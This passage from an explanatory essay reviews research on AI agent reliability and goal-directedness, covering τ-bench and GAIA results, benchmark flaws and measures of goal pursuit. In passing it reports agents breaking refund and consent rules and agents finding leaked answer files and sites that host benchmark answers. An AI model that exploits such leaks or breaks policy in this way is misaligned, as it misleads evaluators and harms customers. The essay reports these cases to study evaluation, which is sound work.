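The low scores partly reflect strict grading. An attempt passes only if it includes every expected call with the expected arguments and reproduces every expected result, so an agent that helps the customer in another way can fail. A model that judged the conversations gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness. A smaller Gemma model played all the customers, which may have given the Gemma models an advantage.

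The difference between the two columns is more informative than the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least once on about a third of the tasks it also passed at least once. Some of those failures may have been different routes to a good result, but they would still matter to a company that needs the same procedure every time.

### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of repeated attempts. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning over several steps.

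The researchers ran each task five times. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero. They then varied the conditions:

- GPT-4o reworded each request in five ways without changing its meaning.
- Tool calls failed at random, with a probability of 20 percent, in ways such as timing out or returning a server error.
- Tools used different names for their fields and different formats for dates and times.

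After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the transcripts and looked for broken rules.

Accuracy improved much more than reliability. The study's dashboard, Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, covers 15 agents whose accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent. Their overall reliability, the average of their consistency, predictability and robustness scores, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

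The dashboard's results for individual models show which parts of reliability changed. The table compares Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku*, for a small model from 2024, with *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* on the airline tasks:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
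| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Rule compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |

Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 59 percentage points, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.07. The consistency score for a task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does an agent that fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

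The small increase in consistency is misleading on its own because a model that fails a task every time also counts as consistent. The numbers in the table fit three runs of each task, not the five that the paper describes. If there were three, Claude 3 Haiku had the same outcome every time on 19 of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did on 21. But Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in only 16 of its 78 runs, so it can't have passed more than three tasks every time. GPT-5.5 must have passed 18 or 19 every time, which gives it a pass^3 of about 70 percent, compared with at most 12 percent for Claude 3 Haiku.

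Rabanser and colleagues defined consistency this way so that a more accurate agent wouldn't automatically count as more reliable. Their measure is useful for predicting what an agent will do. Pass^k is more useful for knowing whether an agent will complete the task every time, and it improved greatly on these tasks.

Progress was slower on GAIA, where Princeton HAL reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. It gives GPT-5.5 an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their attempts vary more. Agents were also more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them.

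### Confidence, rules and failed tools

Calibration measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. An agent that is 80 percent confident should succeed about 80 percent of the time. The score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate. That gap averaged 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 11 for GPT-5.5.

Rabanser and colleagues count this as a clear improvement, but on the airline tasks higher accuracy could explain almost all of it. An agent that always claimed 90 percent confidence would score 0.305 with Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.895 with GPT-5.5's, which is very close to the models' real scores.

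Discrimination is a better test of whether an agent can recognise its own mistakes. It is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.720 on the airline tasks, which suggests that its confidence carried some information, although the small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. On GAIA, discrimination didn't improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the most recent models.

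The improvement in following rules is easier to interpret. GPT-4o flagged at least one violation in 64 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's airline runs and in 6 percent of GPT-5.5's. The rules included verifying the customer's identity and not making changes the customer hadn't agreed to. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, for example by refunding too much. GPT-4o may have misjudged some transcripts, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

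Most models did almost as well when tools failed as when they worked. Rewording the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a lot of accuracy, but it barely affected most leading models on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading is less likely to send the agent in the wrong direction on the airline tasks because the set of tools is limited, whereas on GAIA it can lead to a completely different web search.

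The test of failed tools was much milder than the 20 percent figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so the share of calls that end in an error is

0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021

or about 2 percent. If the experiments ran this way, many agents would have completed a task without encountering a single error, and the high scores say little about how well they recover.

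In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think this would require 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy for an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks, and they doubt that current agents are on track to reach it. They also concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly.

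### Errors in the benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton HAL, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel a flight against the policy, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Some requests were ambiguous or involved dates that had already passed.

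These errors had a large effect on scores. Princeton HAL recorded 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on all 50 tasks, and 67.7 percent on the 26 sound ones. The model therefore passed about a third of the faulty tasks, and some of those passes may have been mistakes.

An agent can also pass some of the airline tasks by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a program that returned only empty responses. It scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 percent. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, so the correct result is an unchanged database.

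Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways a benchmark can fail. An agent can succeed at the task without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, or the check can pass an agent that hasn't succeeded. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found each problem in seven of them. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100 percent without completing any tasks.

Correcting the answer keys doesn't solve the problem of empty responses, because an accurate refusal and an empty response leave the database in the same state. Evaluators could report a do-nothing agent's score for comparison, or check that the agent explained its refusal. Reading the transcripts, as Rabanser and colleagues did with GPT-4o, also helps. Sierra has since added a viewer to τ-bench's leaderboard so that people can inspect the conversations behind a score.

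### Simulated and real customers

Even with correct answer keys, τ-bench measures how well agents serve a customer played by a language model. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed which model played the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

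They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. They based the levels on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0 percent on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts.

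Chance may explain part of the first result. An agent with a real success rate of 20 percent has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. Chance less easily explains the fall from 60 to 39 percent.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6 percent of the time) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) (39.4 percent). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. Simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions, so a benchmark that uses only simulated customers can miss these differences. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gaps may be smaller with current agents.

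### Answers that agents could look up

In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent design's results from *TAU-bench Airline* because the agent's prompt contained worked examples from the test. Newer models may also have been trained on τ-bench's tasks. This is one reason Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is older than the benchmark.

For the final version of their study, the Princeton researchers closed three leaks in GAIA. The agent had access to a file with the correct answer. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, which revealed that the task was a test. The agent also often went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocked common sites that host the answers.

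They also corrected their consistency measure after four readers pointed out a mistake. The original formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, so an agent that succeeded in four of five attempts got the same consistency score as one that succeeded in three. The much lower consistency scores in early versions of the study are therefore out of date.

### Reliability without a goal

Even if these repairs were complete and an agent passed every airline task on every attempt, it would be no more reliable than the simple script that moves the meeting whenever the forecast shows rain.

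τ-bench makes it fairly easy to succeed through learned habits, because the written policy specifies many of the steps, and requests for refunds or new flights resemble each other. The final database shows only what the agent changed, not why it chose each step.

Inconsistent tool use doesn't rule out a goal. A person trying to get a customer a refund can misread a date on Monday and read it correctly on Tuesday.

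The results under altered conditions are more relevant. An agent pursuing an outcome should do the same thing when a request is reworded without changing its meaning, so the drops on GAIA count somewhat against goal-directed action. However, a model could also have a goal and misread the question. The results with failed tools are weak evidence either way, because probably few errors reached the agents.

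The right final result stayed the same in all these variations. None of them changed the facts so that the usual action would no longer serve the customer's purpose. The meeting example does this when the calendar entry lists an indoor room.

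## What would show that an agent acts toward a goal?

To interpret a test like the one with the indoor room, a researcher needs an account of what goal-directed action is. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists have proposed several, and a system can qualify under one but not another.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. He called this method the **intentional stance**. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

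Dennett contrasted this with predicting a system from its physical properties or from how it was designed to work. Nobody can predict the meeting agent's next call by inspecting billions of parameters, but we can predict it fairly well by assuming that the agent wants the guests to stay dry.

The same sentence predicts what the short script does when it moves the meeting whenever the forecast shows rain. Someone who has read the script gains nothing by explaining its behavior with a desire, but someone who hasn't read it might find that explanation useful. So whether the script passes Dennett's test seems to depend partly on what the observer knows.

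### A measure based on prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. The measure compares two predictions of a system's actions, one made on the assumption that the system pursues a particular goal imperfectly, and the other on the assumption that it picks among the available actions at random.

They represent the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a single decision, the model of imperfect pursuit is

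π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / (sum over all actions d′ of exp(β × E[U | d′, s]))

where s is the situation, d is an action and E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from taking it. The parameter β describes how reliably the system pursues the goal. At zero it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

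where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the system actually does. With several decisions, the scores add up, and π_β also takes later decisions into account.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. If β is log 2, the two exponentials are 2 and 1/2, so the model predicts that the mouse will go toward the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 0.8. This is the best possible fit, and the score is

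0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

| Chance of going toward the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0 | minus infinite | 0.69 |

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. They note that users of the measure could give such avoidance a negative score instead.

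The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In a simulated grid, an optimal policy's score for reaching a target area fell as the researchers enlarged the area. Many policies reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to measure. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing those actions, so researchers learn little by applying the measure to a language model's text alone. Function calls give them a better outcome to measure, such as the state of a calendar.

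Even then, the script gets a perfect score, because it moves the meeting when rain is likely and otherwise leaves it alone. A high score shows that a goal predicts the system's actions in the situations tested, but not what the system would do in other situations.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximise profit fits this definition because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't, since it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

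Their main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse ends up on the side it heads for 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should head left. A mouse with a habit of heading right will keep doing so.

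The experimenter can also test whether the mouse values being on the right for its own sake by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese should then stop adjusting to the ice.

A thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known what the heater would do. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

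A language model's parameters don't change during a task either. But a user can tell the model that a tool now works differently, and the model's next call may change. Whether this counts as adapting its policy or applying a fixed policy to a new input is partly a matter of definition. A practical test only needs to check whether the calls change in the way the goal requires.

### Habits and goals in animals

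Psychologists use a similar test to separate goal-directed actions from habits, but they change the value of the outcome. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for food. Adams then paired the food with a drug that causes nausea and returned the animals to the lever with no food available. Moderately trained animals pressed less.

Leaving out the food was essential because, if pressing had still produced it, the animals could have learned from new experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without the food, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an action can become a habit with enough practice, so that the animal performs it without the goal in mind.

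A recent version also controls for hunger. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice filled up on either the flavour of drink they had earned by pressing or a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour than on the other one, which fullness alone can't explain.

A second standard test changes the connection between the action and the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes experiments in which animals start receiving the food whether or not they press, and then press less. The two tests correspond to two criteria from the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, set out in *GOALIATH*: the animal must know what its action brings about and must want that outcome.

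Neither passing nor failing the first test is conclusive. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats adjusted to the devalued outcome after 16 training sessions but not after 31, as expected if the action had become a habit. But rats with only two or eight sessions didn't adjust either. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal could pass without planning, by storing a prediction of what usually follows each action and combining it with the outcome's new value. That prediction would be out of date if the lever started doing something else, so a thorough test should change both the outcome's value and the action's effect.

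If a language model works toward outcomes it prefers, it should do better work when it values the outcome more. Researchers can test this by changing the outcome described in the prompt. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of prompts for tasks such as writing an essay. The prompts in each pair differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as how many lives of a given nationality it would save. Judges who couldn't see the stakes compared the results. The models didn't reliably do better work for the outcomes they preferred.

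### Five signs to look for

These accounts suggest five signs that researchers can look for in an agent's calls. Biologists use similar markers for animal communication, and *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* lists flexibility and persistence among them. Each sign also has an explanation that doesn't involve a goal:

| Sign | Example from the meeting task | Explanation without a goal | How to test for it |
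|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting to changed consequences | The "move" tool now only makes copies, so the agent also deletes the original | The model learned a standard response to such notices | Make an unfamiliar change that requires an unusual response |
| Persisting after setbacks | A call fails, so the agent finds another route | The model retries after any error, or the harness tells it to continue | Cause the same error when the outcome no longer matters |
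| Taking necessary intermediate steps | The agent checks Friday's calendar before choosing a time | That step usually came first in training | Make the step unnecessary and see whether the agent skips it |
| Ignoring irrelevant cues | An unrelated invitation doesn't affect the agent's choices | The model missed the cue | Check that the model responds to the same cue when it matters |
| Stopping once the goal is achieved | A colleague has already moved the meeting, so the agent leaves it alone | The model stops after a typical number of steps | Vary how soon the agent achieves the goal |

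Most of these tests compare two nearly identical situations, only one of which calls for the action. An agent that keeps trying to move a meeting after the user has cancelled it is probably following a habit, however persistent it looks.

A large enough set of habits could still produce all five signs, though this explanation becomes less plausible as researchers test more kinds of change. An agent may also fail to show a sign only because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by first estimating what the agent can do.

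### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Similarly, an agent that moves the meeting from a rainy Thursday would make the same function calls whether it was trying to keep the guests dry, follow the user's instruction or get a good rating.

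They also describe a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as seeking the black hole. This is a weaker objection to MEG, because when every action has the same expected utility, π_β is uniform and the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence, which is the right conclusion here.

A deeper objection to Dennett's criterion is that if predicting well justifies an attribution, two different attributions can be equally justified. On this view, a score describes how well a model fits a system and doesn't reveal a goal inside it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any system with outputs can be described as pursuing some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could be described as having the goal of doing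 that. An observer has to decide which goals count as meaningful, what counts as adapting, and where the system ends. For a tool-using agent, where the system ends affects whether the goal belongs to the model itself.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that if a system may not be rational, choosing the simplest explanation of its behavior may not show what it wants. For example, a mouse that always avoids cheese might dislike it, or it might want it and always choose wrongly.

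Inferring an agent's goal from its behavior is harder when its beliefs are also unknown. An observer who assumes that a dog wants food can tell where it thinks the food is from where it looks. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit its behavior.

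Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that behaviour can leave an agent's next choice open even when the observer knows its goal. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. Doctors then start giving patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI might have either of these models of what will happen:

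| Model | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to opposite choices. If the observer also knows nothing about how the AI's real goal relates to the one they are measuring, the observer can't rule out any choice in the new situation.

### Narrowing down the candidates

These arguments apply most strongly to an observer who can only watch. A researcher can also change the agent's environment so that the candidate goals would lead to different actions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an observer who can freely change the effects of actions needs only a few experiments to recover an agent's goal as fully as is theoretically possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen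 and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for one class of problems, behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. Bellot and colleagues also find that observing an agent in several environments improves predictions of its behaviour in a new one.

The first two results assume that the agent is pursuing some reward, so they help identify its goal but don't show whether it has one. Arghal and colleagues add that results like Amin and Singh's assume perfect generalisation to new environments, which is unlikely for agents built on language models.

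Still, researchers rarely need to identify a goal exactly. An observer can be confident that a mouse is looking for food without knowing whether it wants cheddar or any cheese. With the indoor room, researchers can distinguish an agent that moves meetings whenever it rains from one that tries to keep people dry, even if they can't distinguish the second from an agent that wants a good rating. Goals may also be easier to infer than beliefs. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy in inferring motivations from behaviour in a navigation task, but less than 50 percent accuracy for belief systems.

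Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. That is most of what a test of a deployed agent requires. Once researchers have specified two explanations that predict different responses to a particular change, the agent's actual response doesn't depend on who observes it.

Evidence from inside the model can narrow the candidate goals further. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this too, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't determine from a network's parameters which task it had learned. But these networks only sorted points into groups, and the classifier had no access to their internal activity.

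Arghal and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in a study of gpt-oss-20b, which had to navigate to a target square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. The model therefore took a necessary intermediate step but sometimes responded to an irrelevant cue, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

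The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and the network identified roughly 70 percent of the squares. On average, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid and not from lacking a goal. However, an inaccurate map will make some mistakes look sensible by chance, and the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better overall, at about 87 percent compared with 82.5 percent for the reconstructed map.

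To show that the model uses this internal map, researchers would need to alter the map and see the model's moves change accordingly. When Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they did so in every layer at once and at certain positions in the text. The model may therefore hold the map without using it to choose its moves.

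## Do controlled tests find goal-directed action?

An agent that builds a poor tower out of toy blocks may be bad at building, or it may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

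### Abilities that go unused

Their score compares a model with itself:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "full use" is the result to expect if the model made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to stack two blocks into the tallest possible tower. Random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. Then

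GD = (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67

A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, so even a model with poor abilities can score 1. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what it could do.

The 18 cm "full use" figure is the average height of the towers built in 10,000 simulations. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could learn its height only by measuring it. Each measurement had a random error, typically about 10 percent of the block's height, but the model could measure as many times as it liked. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. In each simulation, they added errors like these to the true heights and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

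With one reading of each block, a 9 cm block will appear taller than a 10 cm block about 23 percent of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about 1 percent.

The model also had three other tasks. In one, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes added irrelevant passages from Wikipedia to its updates. The last task combined everything, with the heights hidden again.

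In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used three, four and five blocks and 30 random seeds. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

No model clearly achieved a full score on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers couldn't rule out a full score. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it went ahead without them and built worse towers than it could have.

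Taking fewer measurements isn't always a mistake. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, then measured only the two that seemed tallest three more times. It built the best possible tower, so more readings of the short blocks weren't needed. Skipping them didn't lower the score, which depends on the tower's height and not on the number of measurements.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues say suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model itself. Goal-directedness also differed from ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build a given pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose which towers to build.

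Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed below the level expected from full use of its abilities.

*GDM paper*, an online post about the study, draws a different conclusion from the same scores, which is that they leave little room to detect improvement in later models. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95 percent, and even GPT-4 scored over 70. I think both readings are fair, since the shortfall was substantial for some models and very small for the best ones. No one seems to have published a rerun with newer models, so the scores describe early 2025.

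### Why models gather too little information

The researchers tested whether the long context of the larger task had made the models worse at measuring. They led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time, without clearing the context. The models usually did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so context length was not the main problem.

Another possibility is that the models also tended to finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to keep outputs short and complete tasks promptly. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly argues that agents explore too little because developers usually optimise them to complete tasks in few interactions. A model trained this way might have the goal of building a tall tower but give it less weight than the researchers assumed, just as a person stacking blocks for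 a stranger might stop after one measurement.

The models might instead lack an ability that the subtasks don't measure. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, agents that make most of their tool calls correctly often still fail the whole task. If combining the steps is a separate skill, the formula would count a lack of that skill as a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to combine the steps, although on three of the tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

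Studies of other tasks suggest that a model can intend to explore but be unable to. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that telling models to explore changed none of its measures of exploration, while giving them an outside estimate of uncertainty helped somewhat. It concludes that the models intended to explore but couldn't identify where they would learn the most. This explanation fits the block task less well, because Gemini 1.5 Pro had identified the useful action but didn't take it.

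More recent agents also act too early. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failures by agents based on GPT-5-mini. In AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, 11 of 30 failures occurred because the agent changed something before getting the information it needed. In the household game ALFWorld, the figure was 8 of 30. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often agents make this mistake overall. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) compared five models in a navigation task and found that most information gathering came early, but some models did much more of it than others.

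### Keys and mirrored mazes

A task in which the agent can see everything avoids this problem. Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on 300 grids that varied in size and ranged from open spaces to mazes, showing it the whole grid at every step. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent in open grids to 66.6 percent in mazes.

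The researchers then altered the grids without making them harder, by mirroring them, rotating them by 90 degrees, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the target. None of these changes significantly affected the results. A model that had only learned to move right and down should have done worse on some of the altered grids. The model must therefore have been choosing moves according to where the target was, although a general route-finding habit would also produce this result.

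The tests with keys are harder to interpret. The model always fetched a key it needed, but it also picked up a useless one in 17 percent of runs. Even when it didn't pick up the useless key, it sometimes moved toward it, and three-quarters of all its wrong moves in those grids were toward the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one of them passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. This didn't conflict with the goal, because the other route was no shorter, but it shows that something irrelevant to the task influenced the choice.

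The prompt may explain part of both results. It included an explanation of how keys and doors work, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key before opening the door. The successful runs therefore show that the model could follow an explanation of the intermediate step, but not that it could discover the step. The model may have picked up useless keys because it applied the same explanation where there was no door, rather than because it associated keys with progress in games.

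A stronger test would leave out the explanation and let the agent find out that a door won't open. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) draws a similar distinction between changes that come from a description in the prompt and changes that come from the results of a machine's own actions. A model given a description may just be continuing the text as its training data would suggest. The paper discusses states such as anxiety, but the same problem affects tests of goals.

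Arghal and colleagues also hid parts of the grid until the agent came near them. The model retraced its steps for no reason and walked into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, didn't walk into walls, but it also retraced its steps needlessly and moved toward dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning was mostly about the next step from its current position and rarely mentioned what it had done before. The researchers suspect that the models had little training on similar problems, which would mean these failures came from a lack of ability.

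### What the model's activations contain

Researchers call a small network like the one that reconstructed the grid a **probe**. Arghal and colleagues' probe correctly labelled the target's square 83 to 99 percent of the time and the agent's square 72 to 100 percent, depending on the size of the grid. It also gave neighbouring squares the same labels, so the map was blurred, but its best guesses were on average less than two squares from the correct ones, even on the largest grids. It was worse at identifying walls.

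Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time using activity from before the model had written any reasoning, and 66.5 percent of the time using activity from after it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it predicted all five of the first moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. But random guessing is easy to beat here, because routes often continue in a straight line.

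The accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75 percent before the reasoning to 60 percent after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing the surroundings to choosing its next move.

None of this shows that the model uses the information, just as being able to tell the time of day from the shadows in a photograph doesn't show that the photographer looked at them. A probe may also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, the researchers' probe labelled 75.7 percent of squares correctly, but a simpler one that could only add up weighted signals labelled 39.1 percent correctly.

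The researchers tested this by replacing the activity in a single layer with activity from a grid in which the agent or the target was somewhere else. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in every layer at once did change the move, but that is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't show that the map the probe found has any effect.

Real function calls provide better evidence of this type for a simpler decision, whether to call a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied seven open models using pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. A request to write some code led to a function call, and a request to discuss it led to ordinary text. The researchers calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of request, then added that difference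 to one layer's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on something else.

In customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, subtracting the difference prevented 36.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's function calls. Adding it produced a call in 70.0 percent of turns where the model would otherwise have written text. A random change of the same size affected at most 1.5 percent of turns. This internal state therefore affects whether the model calls a function.

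That state is still far from being a goal, because it affects whether the model makes a call but not whether the call is useful. The prompt also caused much of the tendency to call. When Gong and colleagues removed everything from the prompt except the user's request and the instructions for formatting a call, the model had a more than 99 percent chance of starting a call, even if the user only wanted to discuss the code.

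### Conversation as a series of tool calls

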